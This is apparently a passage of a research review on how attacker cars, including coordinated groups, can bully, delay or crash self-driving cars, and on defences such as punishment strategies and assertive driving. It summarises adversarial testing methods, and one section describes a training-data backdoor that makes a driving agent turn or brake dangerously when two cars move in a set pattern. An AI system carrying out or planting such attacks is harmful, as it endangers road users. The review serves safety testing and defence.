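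Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from trial and error, can also find attacks that involve steering. Chang, Vargas and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Falsification of Dynamic Driving Scenarios*, compared it with cross-entropy sampling over 1,000 simulations per run. In a single-lane line of cars, sampling found about 528 successful attacks, compared with 104 for reinforcement learning. On a multi-lane road, where the target cars could change lanes, reinforcement learning found more, with 155 compared with 118 for sampling.

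Reinforcement learning loses that lead when successful attacks are counted per minute of computing time. On the multi-lane road, a simulation took 7.2 seconds with reinforcement learning and 2.2 seconds with sampling, so reinforcement learning produced about 1.3 successful attacks a minute and sampling about 3.2. Chang and colleagues also describe the learned attacks as more realistic because they differ less from normal driving, but the scores for this varied so much between runs that the difference could easily be chance.

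### From open-source software to commercial robotaxis

None of these studies attacked a commercial robotaxi. In *Finding Vulnerabilities of Autonomous Vehicle Stacks to Physical Adversaries* (Celik, Ukkusuri and colleagues, 2025), researchers from the groups behind Acero and *D4+* list closed-track tests as future work. They report finding harmful manoeuvres in simulation, including with openpilot, but their performance figures come from simpler problems such as a grid world and a robot arm.

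Celik and colleagues also say that, to their knowledge, developers don't test for malicious driving. That may be too pessimistic, because Waymo rehearses sudden cut-ins, which also prepares its cars for a hostile driver who makes the same move.

There are also reasons to doubt results from simulators. *On-Demand Scenario Generation for Testing Automated Driving Systems* (2025) reports data errors and long delays in the link between Apollo and CARLA. *Simulator Ensembles for Trustworthy Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) counts a failure as genuine only if it appears in three different simulators, whereas Song and colleagues used one. *Fail2Drive* (2026), a newer set of CARLA tests, doesn't claim that its results transfer directly to real roads.

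Acero's simulated cars also lacked automatic emergency braking. Song and colleagues accept that it might have prevented some of the collisions, but point out that it can miss pedestrians and cyclists, and that hard braking may cause a rear-end crash. *Will it stop?* (Cellina, Donà and colleagues, 2026) describes track tests of two commercial passenger cars approaching a stationary car. Emergency braking mostly began when the time to collision was already short, while adaptive cruise control slowed the cars more gradually. Braking this late may still prevent a crash, but it leaves the driver behind little time to react.

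The attacks also differ in how likely they are to work on a current robotaxi. Blocking the view should be harder against a car with cameras, lidar and radar on several sides, although a truck can still hide a pedestrian from all of them. Knowing the exact margins in Apollo and Autoware doesn't help an attacker predict what Waymo's or Tesla's learned planners will do. Wan and colleagues wrote in 2022 that learned planners were still experimental, which is no longer true. But Waymo's separate safety check applies firm limits, and an overly cautious limit could rule out a safe path.

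An attacker's greatest obstacle is getting to practice on the target car's software. Anyone can download openpilot or Autoware and practice causing crashes thousands of times in a simulator, but Waymo and Tesla don't offer their driving software for download. This obstacle matters less for an attack like the one on Apollo's lane changes, which needs much less preparation than a calculated crash.

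The evidence from real roads is only indirect. Song and colleagues point to a 2020 video in which a passing car made a Tesla on Autopilot steer off the road until the Tesla's driver took over. The other driver seems to have been aggressive but not malicious, and Tesla has since replaced that software.

Standstills are just as hard to interpret. Popa (2026) reports in *Waymo robotaxis stalled and caught fire on July 4* that Waymo cars blocked traffic in San Francisco in July 2026 because they had run out of charge. In interviews for *A User-driven Design Framework for Robotaxi* (2026), users described overly cautious driving, including one stop of more than 30 minutes, and said that other cars cut in front of robotaxis. The users' accounts are consistent with the caution that Wan and colleagues exploited, but they don't show what made the cars stop.

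## What can several cars do that one cannot?

A single attacker car usually leaves the self-driving car a way out, which other attacker cars can block. Suppose a self-driving car is in the middle lane of a motorway at 25 m/s when an attacker on its left starts to move into its lane. The self-driving car can brake, speed up, or move into the right-hand lane. A second attacker driving more slowly in front prevents it from speeding up, a third alongside on the right prevents the lane change, and a fourth close behind makes braking dangerous.

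A self-driving car's risk of being hit from behind depends on how quickly the driver following it reacts. *Traffic models with adversarial vehicle behaviour* (Groza, 2017) assumes a reaction time of 1.5 seconds for an ordinary driver, under 1 second for an experienced one and about 2 seconds for an older one. At 25 m/s, a car travels 37.5 m in 1.5 seconds, so an ordinary driver following 20 m behind a self-driving car will hit it if it brakes as hard as it can, even if both cars have equally good brakes. An attacker who wants to stay out of the crash would therefore avoid driving directly behind the self-driving car.

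Trapping a car often takes fewer attackers because a concrete barrier or a full lane of traffic already blocks one way out.

Several cars can also delay a self-driving car without threatening it. On a road with two lanes in each direction, a self-driving car can overtake one slow car. Two slow cars side by side hold it back while they stay there, much as the highway patrol did on Interstate 280. At 10 m/s instead of 25 m/s, 10 km takes about 17 minutes instead of 7. But this would delay a human driver just as much, because it works by blocking both lanes. A coalition (a set of attacker cars acting together against one self-driving car) exploits the car's software only if the coalition's plan depends on how that software reacts.

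### When is a failure coordinated?

In a coordinated failure, the attackers together cause the self-driving car to fail, and none of them would have done so alone. A crash with two attackers nearby isn't necessarily a coordinated failure, because one of them may have been able to cause it alone.

*Failure-Scenario Maker for Rule-Based Agent using Multi-agent Adversarial Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, 2019) gives a way to test in a simulator whether a self-driving car's failure required more than one other car. After a failure, its program, FailMaker, reruns the scene with the self-driving car and one other car at a time. If the self-driving car still fails, that other car is a "class 1" contributor. FailMaker then tries the remaining cars in pairs, with the same random events. Two cars that cause the failure only as a pair are "class 2" contributors, and the failure is coordinated.

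The number of runs grows quickly with group size. With ten other cars, there are 10 single cars, 45 pairs and 120 groups of three to test. Wachi argues that small groups are enough in practice, because real accidents usually involve only a few cars.

One weakness of his test is that it removes the other cars from the road. Suppose one car brakes hard in front of the self-driving car while another drives normally in the next lane, and the self-driving car crashes because it can't swerve. If removing either car prevents the crash, both count as class 2 contributors, even though only one attacked. A better test would keep the other car on the road and make it drive normally.

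The distinction also matters for newer tools. *Adversarial Generation and Collaborative Evolution of Safety-Critical Scenarios for Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) starts with a single attacker and then alters the paths of selected background vehicles. A crash in such a scene involves several vehicles positioned by a program, but their drivers wouldn't all need to be attackers.

### Attackers that also want to drive well

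FailMaker trains its attackers by reinforcement learning. If their only goal were to make the self-driving car fail, they would simply drive into it, which would reveal little about its software. Wachi therefore gives each attacker $i$ a reward with two parts at each time step $t$:

$$r_i^t = \hat r_i^t + \alpha\,\bar r_i^t$$

The personal reward $\hat r$ is for staying near the centre of the road and arriving quickly. The adversarial reward $\bar r$ is for contributing to a failure, and $\alpha$ sets its weight.

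The program gets the result only at the end of a run, when the self-driving car has either failed or not, so it must then determine which actions to reward. It uses the test above to identify the attackers that contributed to the failure, then gives more of the reward to actions taken close to the self-driving car. The weight is $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ sets how fast the weight falls. In a simple test world where Wachi set $\beta$ to 2, an attacker half a unit farther away than another got 37% as much reward. A car that helps by blocking an exit from a distance therefore gets little reward, which may discourage some forms of teamwork.

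Failures are rare early in training, so FailMaker also stores them separately from successful runs and trains the attackers on both. Otherwise, the attackers would learn almost entirely from runs without failures.

Wachi tested the method in AirSim, a driving simulator, on a two-lane, one-way road. The self-driving car followed a set path and kept its distance from the closest car. It failed if it had an accident or arrived very late. The table shows how often it failed in 1,000 runs.

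| Other cars | One other car | Two other cars |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary cars | 3.4% | 5.2% |
| Attackers that don't care about their own driving | 98.0% | 100% |
| Attackers with both rewards, without FailMaker's other methods | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| FailMaker's attackers | 78.1% | 84.5% |

FailMaker's attackers failed at their own driving in only about 3% of runs, a rate similar to that of ordinary cars. In one example, a single attacker made the self-driving car hit a rock without touching anything itself.

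The second attacker raised the failure rate by only 6.4 percentage points. If two attackers worked independently and each succeeded 78.1% of the time, at least one would succeed in

$$1-(1-0.781)^2 \approx 95\%$$

of runs. The actual figure of 84.5% is lower, so the totals give no sign that the attackers gained from working together. They may even have got in each other's way. Some of the failures could still have been coordinated, but Wachi doesn't report how many belonged to each class.

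Even the 6.4 points may not come from the second attacker. With a single attacker, adding the search for contributors should have made little difference, because there is nobody else to rule out, yet it raised the failure rate from 42.3% to 65.6%. Results may therefore vary a lot from one training run to the next.

The self-driving car in this 2019 study was also far simpler than current ones. It reacted only to the nearest car, an obvious weakness against two attackers. More recent work has tested pairs of attackers against learned planners in recorded city traffic.

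### How a program picks its attackers

Adversarial World Modeling, a method by Nie and colleagues, generates the attackers with a model that forecasts traffic. The model builds eight seconds of traffic one short movement at a time, choosing each movement from a list of 1,024. The team added a label that sets whether the model drives a car normally or as an attacker. Changing the label changes how the car behaves but leaves the rest of the simulation as it was.

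The program chooses at most two attackers in each scene:

1. It plays the scene with every car driving normally. It scores each car on how close it comes to the self-driving car, how short the time to collision gets, and whether it blocks or cuts in. It subtracts points for leaving the road, hitting fixed objects or moving in ways a real car couldn't.
2. It keeps up to five candidates. After the first, it adds a car only if that car poses a threat at moments when the others don't.
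3. A trained network picks the main attacker.
4. The program plays the scene again with that car attacking, and another network ranks the possible partners.
5. A final network estimates the probability that the best partner would make things worse for the self-driving car. The program adds the partner only if this probability is high enough.

This avoids trying every possible pair, but it can miss two cars that are dangerous only together. If the program scores both as harmless, it won't make either a candidate.

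### Who gets the credit?

The attackers learn from the planner's utility $U$, its total score for progress minus safety penalties over the whole scene. Suppose $U$ is 1.0 with no attacker, 0.9 when only car A attacks, 0.95 when only car B attacks, and 0.4 when both do. The separate attacks lower $U$ by 0.1 and 0.05, or 0.15 in total, while the joint attack lowers it by 0.6. The difference of 0.45, three-quarters of the joint loss, arises only because the cars attack together. If a score below 0.5 counts as a failure, the joint attack causes a coordinated failure.

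Nie and colleagues calculate how much each attacker contributed by making it drive normally while the other still attacks:

$$\Delta_A = U(\{B\})-U(\{A,B\}) = 0.95-0.4 = 0.55$$

$$\Delta_B = U(\{A\})-U(\{A,B\}) = 0.9-0.4 = 0.5$$

They also calculate what the team achieved, by making both cars drive normally:

$$\Delta_{\text{team}} = U(\varnothing)-U(\{A,B\}) = 1.0-0.4 = 0.6$$

Each attacker's reward is a weighted sum of its own contribution and the team's. When both weights are one half, B's reward is nearly as large as A's (0.55 versus 0.575), although B does little damage alone.

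The team's contribution matters most when either attacker alone would have been enough. Suppose $U$ falls to 0.4 whether A attacks, B attacks or both do. If both attack, making one of them drive normally leaves $U$ at 0.4, so each car's individual contribution is zero. Without the team reward, neither would learn that attacking works.

These contributions are good for training but not for dividing blame. In the original example, they add up to $0.55 + 0.5 = 1.05$, more than the total loss of 0.6, because each includes the full 0.45 from acting together. The Shapley value, a standard way of dividing a joint result, averages what each car adds when it joins first and when it joins second. It gives A $(0.1+0.55)/2 = 0.325$ and B $(0.05+0.5)/2 = 0.275$, which add up to 0.6.

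The method worked better when each attacker received separate credit, which lowered the planner's score in closed-loop simulation from 75.86 to 71.71 out of 100. When the team gave every candidate the same reward, the score fell only to 75.10.

The rule for adding a partner requires only that the partner lower $U$ a little further, which is less strict than the definition of a coordinated failure. If both attackers together brought $U$ down to 0.85, a drop exactly equal to the sum of their separate effects, B would still qualify as a partner. The number of pairs the program uses therefore doesn't show how many failures were coordinated.

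### What the attackers achieved

Nie and colleagues tested seven planners in difficult scenes from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. They compared a simulation in which the surrounding cars drove normally with one in which up to two of them attacked at a time. The mean score fell from 70.24 to 67.46. Every planner did worse, by 1.25 to 4.15 points, including those the attackers hadn't trained against.

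The attackers mostly slowed the self-driving cars and left them less time to avoid a collision, but caused few extra crashes. Averaged over the seven planners, the progress score fell by 4.6 points, the time-to-collision score by 3.6, and the score for avoiding collisions by only 0.4. This last score rose slightly for two planners. Such attacks would therefore work for someone who wants to cause delay, but would usually fail for a fraudster who needs a crash.

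A check on each proposed attack move also limited the damage. If a move was physically implausible or invalid on the map, the attacker drove normally for that step. This happened about half the time, compared with about 6% in the simulation of normal traffic.

The comparison between one and two attackers is more informative about coordination. The table gives scores for Plan-R1, the planner that the attackers trained against. The last column shows how much the simulated traffic differed from recorded driving, and lower figures mean more realistic traffic.

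| Attackers | Planner's score | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 75.86 | 1.04 |
| Always one | 74.40 | 1.38 |
| A partner only when it should help | 71.71 | 1.55 |
| Always two if a partner is available | 69.60 | 2.35 |

One attacker lowered the score by 1.5 points and a forced pair lowered it by 6.3, more than four times as much. This is the best evidence in these studies that two cars can do more than twice as much damage as one. But the forced pairs strayed 70% further from recorded driving than the single attackers, so some of the extra damage may come from more unusual driving rather than teamwork.

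The team's other test found a smaller difference. This test ran short forecasts outside the full simulator, with a separate version of the attackers. One attacker lowered the planner's average utility by 0.025, and a forced pair lowered it by 0.040, or 1.6 times as much.

A partner often didn't help the attacker. The program found a possible partner in 72% of scenes, but adding one made things worse for the planner in only 34%. In many scenes, one attacker can already cause all the trouble possible, or the partner is too far away to matter.

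It is also unclear how often pairs were active in the full simulation. Nie and colleagues report an average of 1.92 active attackers for Plan-R1 in one set of figures and 1.34 selected per scene in another, with the same final score, and they don't explain the difference.

The survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026) points out that searches of this kind are for testing driving policies and don't model how people behave. They also have to balance how dangerous a scene is against whether it could really happen. The 2.78-point fall is therefore evidence of weaknesses in the planners, but it doesn't measure how often two drivers would find and use them.

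### Retraining against the attackers

Nie and colleagues then kept the attackers fixed and retrained Plan-R1 against them. This is adversarial training, in which a planner trains on situations generated to make it fail.

The retraining concentrates on the cases where the planner does worst compared with its original version. Suppose the program gives a pair attack a 10% probability in some scene, and the pair causes more trouble than the single attacker. An ordinary average would give the pair 10% of the weight. The retraining averages only the worst quarter of outcomes, so the pair gets $0.10/0.25 = 40\%$. If its probability is 25% or more, it gets all the weight. This gives rare but serious pair attacks more influence on training.

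The planner must also stay close to its original behaviour in normal traffic, because otherwise it could learn to survive attacks by driving too cautiously everywhere.

The retrained planner improved most in difficult scenes:

| Test | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Difficult nuPlan scenes, replayed traffic | 77.45 | 80.05 |
| Randomly chosen nuPlan scenes, reactive traffic | 90.04 | 90.71 |
| InterPlan, with added hazards and dense traffic | 56.64 | 58.74 |
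| The team's own scenes with jaywalking pedestrians | 34.89 | 40.70 |

It also lost less under attack, 3.14 points instead of 4.15. That is a reduction of about a quarter, so the attacks still worked.

Retraining also seems to have reduced the planner's progress. In the simulation with normal traffic, its collision score improved from 89.15 to 93.38, but its progress score fell from 87.93 to 83.60. A planner that gives up progress to avoid collisions may be safer against a coalition but easier for a single driver to bully. Nie and colleagues didn't test the retrained planner against bullying.

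Without the protection for normal driving, the planner scored slightly higher in difficult scenes (80.20) but dropped to 88.60 in randomly chosen ones, below its score before retraining. Training on the average attack instead of the worst ones left the planner at 76.80 in difficult scenes, also below its original score in those scenes.

Nie and colleagues don't claim that the planner is now safe from all attacks. They tested at most two attackers at a time, and the attackers were limited to behavior the traffic model could generate.

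### Two cars as a secret signal

Several cars could also act as a signal. In *Temporal Logic-Based Multi-Vehicle Backdoor Attacks against Offline RL Agents*, Chen, Feng and colleagues (2025) trained simulated self-driving cars to drive normally until two other cars moved in a particular pattern, and then to do something dangerous. A hidden response that someone plants in software during training is called a backdoor.

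Driving alone isn't enough for this attack, because the attacker must first tamper with the training data. Chen and colleagues imagine a dishonest outside company that labels recordings for a developer. The company adds examples in which the pattern appears and the self-driving car suddenly turns left or brakes, and it changes the rewards so that the car learns to do the same. These examples made up 10% of the data in the main tests. The attacker doesn't need to know how the developer will train the car.

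To produce the examples, the team described each pattern in temporal logic, a formal language for what must happen and when. For two cars passing together, the condition is

$$\Phi = \mathbf{F}_{[t_1,t_2]}\,(\text{car 1 in region } R_1)\;\wedge\;\mathbf{F}_{[t_1,t_2]}\,(\text{car 2 in region } R_2)$$

Here $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some point in this time window" and $\wedge$ means "and". A program varied the cars' starting positions and speeds until both conditions held.

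The team used MetaDrive, a simulator that gives the car a processed description of its surroundings instead of camera images. The table shows how often the car failed to reach its destination safely when the pattern appeared. These results are for the training method from the team's main tests, with a sudden left turn as the dangerous action.

| Pattern | Easy roads | Medium roads | Hard roads |
|---|---|---|---|
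| Two cars pass on both sides at once | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One car passes while another overtakes | 100% | 89% | 100% |
| One car brakes ahead while another overtakes | 90% | 73% | 56% |

Without the pattern, the same cars always arrived on the easy roads and failed 15% to 34% of the time on the others. A car trained on clean data failed 23% of the time on the medium roads and 18% on the hard ones, so the tampering would be hard to notice from failure rates alone.

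The attack was less reliable against other training methods. On hard roads, a car trained only to imitate recorded driving failed 31% of the time with the pattern and 35% without it.

At first, the backdoor also responded to the wrong movements. A car trained to react to two passing cars reacted just as strongly to one, failing in every test on all three kinds of road. Chen and colleagues mostly fixed this by adding training examples of similar movements in which the self-driving car drove correctly. False triggers then caused failures in at most 13% of tests.

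When the planted pattern used only one car, the self-driving car failed every time on all three kinds of road. A second car mainly makes the pattern rarer, so that ordinary traffic doesn't trigger the backdoor and expose it. Adding more cars made the attack less reliable at the same level of tampering.

The two-car signal is rare, but it would occur by chance too often to stay hidden in a large fleet. In recordings of American roads from 2005 and 2006, two cars passed together in about 0.13% of passing events. If other cars passed the fleet's cars a million times, this would happen about 1,300 times. That many sudden left turns would soon lead the company to investigate.

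Existing defences gave only partial protection. Smoothing out sudden actions in the training data cut failures from 100% to between 21% and 31% when the dangerous action was braking, but failures stayed at 100% when it was a left turn. Another defence, which limits the influence of unusual training examples and adds random noise, left failures at 100% for both actions.

Chen and colleagues didn't test a real car. Someone would also have to corrupt a large share of a company's training data, which would be difficult at a company that collects and checks its own data.

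### Two pedestrians and a printed flower

Attackers who work together can also make a false signal look larger and last longer. Jamshidiyan Tehrani, Gabriel and colleagues (2026), in *Dynamic Deception*, tested this with pedestrians in the driving simulator CARLA. They put a red flower on the pedestrians' shirts, containing a hidden pattern that makes image software detect a stop sign. One shirt is much smaller than a stop sign, so they split the image between two people, and the halves lined up in the car's camera view.

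When the two people walked beside the road at about the car's speed, the car stopped for the false sign in 5 of 10 runs. It never stopped when one person wore the whole image or when two people stood still. Walking probably helped by keeping the image in view longer.

The hidden pattern may not have mattered much. Two people wearing the plain flower stopped the car in 3 of 10 runs, and two in ordinary shirts stopped it in 1 of 10. With so few runs, the difference between 5 stops with the pattern and 3 without it could easily be chance. The team also chose the only driving program of 27 that obeyed stop signs the way they wanted, so the result may not apply to other programs. Like the lidar attack with objects beside a parked car, this attack deceives the sensors rather than manipulating the car by driving.

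### What human drivers could do

None of these studies used human drivers for the attacker cars. The simulated attackers could time their movements far more precisely than people can, and their training used information that drivers on the road don't have.

Timing matters more for some attacks than for others. Suppose two drivers try to act at an agreed moment, and their timing errors are independent and normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.5 seconds. They will act within 0.5 seconds of each other about 52% of the time, but within 0.2 seconds only about 22% of the time. If one driver instead has to react to the other, the second driver acts only after Groza's 1.5-second reaction time.

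Drivers working together could probably box a car in or slow it down, but causing a crash that depends on two exact movements would be much harder. When blocking a lane, if two cars are each 5 m long and one passes the other at a relative speed of 2 m/s, they overlap for five seconds, so a driver who is half a second early or late still blocks it. Small errors spoiled about three-quarters of Acero's replayed attacks, even though those used only one attacker car. If each of two attackers had the same one-in-four chance and both had to succeed, the attack would work about once in 16 attempts.

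Human drivers would also know much less about their target. FailMaker's training program had access to every car's observations and the self-driving car's rules. Nie and colleagues trained their attackers on 90,000 scenes, using the planner's score to judge each attack. Two drivers would have to practise together, and on the road they could see how a self-driving car moves but not its planner's score or the other manoeuvres it considered.

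The attackers in Adversarial World Modeling lowered the scores of planners they hadn't trained against, so an attacker may not need to know everything about a particular car. But all of those planners were research software, and a computer chose the attackers' movements. Staged-crash rings coordinate cars against human drivers, but that doesn't show whether people could do the same to a robotaxi that monitors every side and reacts faster than a human driver.

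The studies also don't compare two attackers who cooperate with two who attack independently. Without that comparison, even a test with human drivers couldn't separate the effect of teamwork from the effect of a second aggressive car.

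## How can a self-driving car be made harder to exploit?

Training a planner on staged attacks may not protect it from bullying. To discourage bullying, a carmaker has to change what the other driver gains from it. The car could delay a bully later, give way less often, or be harder to recognise as self-driving. Feints and attempted crashes need other defences, such as a planner that accounts for possible deception by other drivers.

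### A penalty without a crash

In the narrow-road game, a car can deter rational drivers by refusing to yield slightly more than 1% of the time, but only by causing some crashes. Cooper, Lee and colleagues looked for a harmless penalty in *Stackelberg Punishment and Bully-Proofing Autonomous Vehicles*, the 2019 study with the one-lane bridge. A Stackelberg punishment is the car's best strategy among those that hold the other driver's payoff at or below a cap $\theta$:

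$$\max_{\pi_A}\; V_A(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_B(\pi_A, M(\pi_A)) \le \theta$$

Here $\pi_A$ is the car's strategy and $M(\pi_A)$ is the driver's best response to it. $V_A$ and $V_B$ are the resulting expected payoffs for the car and the driver.

Maximum punishment, which game theorists call minimax, pushes the driver's payoff as low as possible, however badly the car does. On the bridge, the car would block the driver forever and never arrive itself. With no cap, the car would do best by bullying the driver and always crossing first. A low cap makes it block the driver for a limited time and then move on.

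To calculate the strategy, Cooper and colleagues reduced the bridge to four positions for each car and looked ahead ten moves per player, which still produced a tree of 2.6 million situations. They don't expect a fast method for games that involve simultaneous moves or chance, and real traffic involves both.

### The bridge experiment

The team recruited 55 people online to play 20 rounds each against a virtual self-driving car. In half the rounds, the participant's car started closer to the bridge and had the right of way. Participants earned 13 cents per round, minus one cent for every two seconds they took to get across.

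For the 18 people in the control group, the car always backed off when a participant forced their way onto the bridge. For the other 37, it also backed off, but in the next round it drove onto the bridge first and blocked the participant for 18 seconds, which limited their pay for that round to about 2 cents. The car went back to normal driving once the participant stopped forcing their way onto the bridge.

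In the simplified game, a driver earns 12 cents if the car lets them go first and 10 cents if the car goes first without dawdling. Bullying the car therefore saves the driver about 4 seconds, while the punishment delays them by 18 seconds.

About 15% of participants in each group never bullied the car. All 16 control participants who bullied it once did so again, compared with 17 of the 31 who faced punishment. Chance alone would rarely produce such a large difference (p = 0.0016). One participant in the punished group wrote that what they gained from bullying "was quickly lost in the next round". In the punished group, 73% described their own driving as fair, compared with 32% in the control group.

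The punishment reduced repeat bullying but didn't end it. More than half of the people who faced it tried again, though most of those gave up after a few rounds. The punishing car also honked, both while someone was bullying it and throughout the round of punishment, so it is unclear how much of the effect came from the delay. Cooper and colleagues say that without the horn people didn't understand why the car was behaving that way. The comments suggest that the lost time mattered more, but confirming that would require an experiment that tests the horn and the delay in separate groups.

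The participants were also playing for pennies with no risk of injury, so people may be more or less cautious on a real road. Fear of a crash could make them more careful, but in Soni and Fox's 2026 experiment, pedestrians facing a real, slow vehicle deliberately tested it.

### Would the car meet the bully again?

The punishment works only if the driver expects to meet the car again. A driver gains 4 seconds by bullying the car and loses 18 if punished, so one who cares only about time should stop bullying if the chance of punishment exceeds 4/18, or about 22%. The chance was 100% in the experiment.

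Encounters on real roads are mostly anonymous. Waymo's 4,488 cars serve 15 metropolitan areas, an average of about 300 in each. If each car stored records of only its own encounters and drivers met the cars at random, a driver who had bullied one Waymo would have about a 0.3% chance of meeting the same car next. Sharing the records across the fleet would remove this problem, because any car could recognise the driver's number plate.

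A shared memory would create other problems, though. A number plate identifies a vehicle rather than its driver, so the fleet might punish a bully's spouse or the next person to rent the car. The software would need to distinguish bullying from honest mistakes. Suppose 2% of drivers who meet a robotaxi at a junction bully it, and the software catches 90% of them but wrongly flags 2% of everyone else. Slightly more than half of the flagged drivers would be innocent. The company would also be keeping records on people who never agreed to deal with it.

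Blocking someone for 18 seconds also delays the robotaxi's passenger and everyone queuing behind. A driver who deliberately holds up traffic may be breaking the law, and a company would find it hard to defend programming its cars to do so. A fleet could more safely withhold favours, for example by not letting a known bully go first when the car has priority. This is a milder penalty, so it would also deter less.

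Another option is to reward drivers for cooperating. *Carrot and stick*, a 2018 driving-simulator study with 39 participants, tested showing other road users how cooperative a driver had been, and compensating drivers with points for time they gave up. Both methods require identifying drivers, so they raise the same privacy questions.

Penalties may also work better when road users help set them. In *Effective Policies and Social Norms in the Presence of Driverless Cars*, Cabrales, Kendall and Sánchez (2019) ran a laboratory game in which 326 people repeatedly chose to drive fast, drive slowly or let the car drive itself. Fast driving paid most if there was no crash, but it raised the risk for everyone. A fine set by the experimenters did not change behaviour. When participants could pay to increase the fine for fast drivers, fewer people drove fast, although the chance of a fine was the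 same.

A penalty chosen by a robotaxi company looks more like the experimenters' fine. Average speed did not fall under the successful fine, and Cabrales and colleagues suggest that some people switched from automated mode to driving themselves because the roads were safer. The game didn't include right of way or any real driving, so it is only loosely relevant to bullying.

### Driving more assertively

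A self-driving car can give bullies fewer chances to exploit it by driving more assertively, rather than by punishing them. In *Waymo’s Self-Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (Bindley, 2025), Waymo's product director Chris Ludwick said the company had been trying to make its cars "confidently assertive". He said this was necessary to expand in San Francisco, because cars that are too passive disrupt traffic. For example, the cars now cross a double yellow line to get round a stopped delivery truck.

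The Intelligent Driver Model shows what a more assertive setting would change. In the earlier example, a car with a headway of 1.5 seconds brakes at 3.4 m/s² when someone cuts in 20 m ahead at the same speed. With a headway of 1 second, the desired gap falls from 39.5 m to 27 m, and

$$\dot v = 1-\left(\frac{25}{30}\right)^{4}-\left(\frac{27}{20}\right)^{2} \approx -1.3\ \text{m/s}^2$$

The car's steady following gap at 25 m/s also shrinks from about 55 m to 38 m, which leaves less room for anyone to cut in. However, the car has half a second less to react if the one ahead brakes hard.

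Assertive driving helps most against people who take advantage of a car's hesitation, such as the drivers who wouldn't let Uber's test cars take their turn at four-way stops. It helps less against a driver who has already pulled out in front of the car, because the car still has to brake.

People complained after Waymo changed its cars' driving style. A pedestrian told Bindley that a Waymo had started to accelerate as soon as he was past its front. Another Waymo set off from a four-way stop with the car beside it instead of waiting its turn, then changed lanes without signalling. Police in San Bruno stopped one for an illegal U-turn in September 2025. Some passengers preferred the new style, including one who had avoided taking Waymos downtown because they got stuck.

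Waymo reported 91% fewer crashes involving serious injury than human drivers, and eWeek's *Waymo’s Driverless Cars Cut Serious Crashes by 91%, New Data Shows* adds that there were 96% fewer injury crashes at intersections. Those figures make it unlikely that Waymo's cars have become dangerous overall. But they combine many cities and include driving from before the cars became more assertive, so they can't show how that change affected safety.

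Later incidents don't settle the question either. *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones* (Maxwell, 2026) summarises a CNN investigation that found close calls with pedestrians and cyclists, but readers who wrote in for Axios' *What San Francisco readers really think about Waymo* (2026) still described cars that froze or overreacted to minor obstacles. California's freeway ban in November 2026 is also inconclusive, as the cars may have entered construction zones simply because they failed to recognise a closure.

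Some cars let the person in the driver's seat choose how assertive the software is, which makes any particular car harder for others on the road to predict. One driver interviewed for *Navigating Algorithmic Opacity* (2026) had picked settings called "Mad Max" and "Assertive", and another found "Chill" so cautious that the car stopped completely for a speed bump. The study also describes drivers of other cars treating a large following gap as a chance to merge. However, owners have to learn by trial and error what the settings do.

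No published figures seem to show whether people bully Waymo's cars less now. *Characterizing Driver Interactions with Autonomous Vehicles via Response Maps* (Broaddus, DiPirro and colleagues, 2026) found that people in a driving simulator accelerated and braked differently around self-driving cars that yielded, refused to yield or responded to them. A car's driving style can therefore change how people drive near it, but not necessarily for the better, because some may back off while others race to get ahead.

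### Planning for the other driver's reaction

A planner can also choose when to be assertive by predicting how the other driver will respond. Sadigh's *Influencing Interactions Between Human Drivers and Autonomous Vehicles* criticises planners that treat people as moving obstacles. A driver who wants to change lanes on a busy road edges towards the next lane, and the car behind usually slows down. A planner that ignores this reaction may wait indefinitely for a gap.

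Sadigh's method first learns what drivers care about, such as avoiding collisions and staying in their lane, from people's choices in a driving simulator. It then predicts the driver's response $u_H^*$ to each action $u_R$ the car could take and picks the action with the highest reward for the car:

$$u_R^{*} = \arg\max_{u_R} R_R\big(x,\; u_R,\; u_H^{*}(x,u_R)\big)$$

where $x$ is the present state of the road. This is a Stackelberg game in which the car leads and the human follows, as in the bridge study. Sadigh reports that in user studies from 2016 to 2018 such cars changed lanes and coordinated at intersections safely and efficiently.

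The driver may also be trying to influence the car. *Hierarchical Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Fisac, Bronstein and colleagues, 2018) describes a planner that accounts for influence in both directions. It solves a simplified game over a long period to judge which positions are worth reaching, then uses the result to plan the next few moments in detail. A car that plans further ahead could predict, for example, that letting someone alongside now will leave it boxed in later.

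These planners depend on an accurate model of the other driver. If the car edges out because it predicts that a driver will slow down, an attacker can keep going, and the car will crash unless it brakes late. An attacker who knew the model could behave like a cooperative driver at first to draw the car out.

An accurate model doesn't guarantee protection from bullying either. *Game-Theoretic Planning for Autonomous Driving among Risk-Aware Human Drivers* (Chandra, Wang and colleagues, 2022) describes a planner that recognises aggressive drivers, yields to them and keeps a greater distance. This is a sensible way to avoid a crash with a reckless driver, but it also rewards anyone who pretends to be one. These planners are all older research systems. Commercial cars have since moved to learned planners, which may pick up some of the same give-and-take from recordings of human drivers.

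### Cars that look like any other

Drivers can't single out a self-driving car if they can't recognise it. In 2016 Volvo planned to leave its pilot cars unmarked. The game of Chicken shows why this could work and when it would stop working.

Leaving self-driving cars unmarked helps protect them from bullying, but the protection weakens as they become more common. Suppose human drivers refuse to yield 3% of the time and self-driving cars always yield. If drivers can spot the self-driving cars, they can push in front of every one. If they can't, and a fifth of all cars are self-driving, the chance that an oncoming car won't yield is 0.8 × 3% = 2.4%. That is above the 1% threshold, so pushing in is not worth the risk. Once more than two-thirds of cars are self-driving, the chance falls below 1%, and drivers can push in front of any car.

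People may also recognise a self-driving car by how it drives. *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* (2026) summarises research based on Waymo's recordings in which people followed self-driving cars more closely than human-driven ones, and notes that another study found the same behind an instrumented test car. People may have recognised those cars by their equipment or responded to smoother, steadier driving. If the driving style was the cause, removing the markings wouldn't help.

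Participants in *Towards Human-Centric Evaluation of Interaction-Aware Automated Vehicle Controllers* (2025) had no clear information about what kind of vehicle they were meeting, but some still described certain vehicles as more assertive, more aggressive or harder to read. Everyone who noticed a difference changed how they drove, some by keeping a larger distance. A driver who follows an unmarked self-driving car for a minute could also recognize it if it consistently leaves large gaps.

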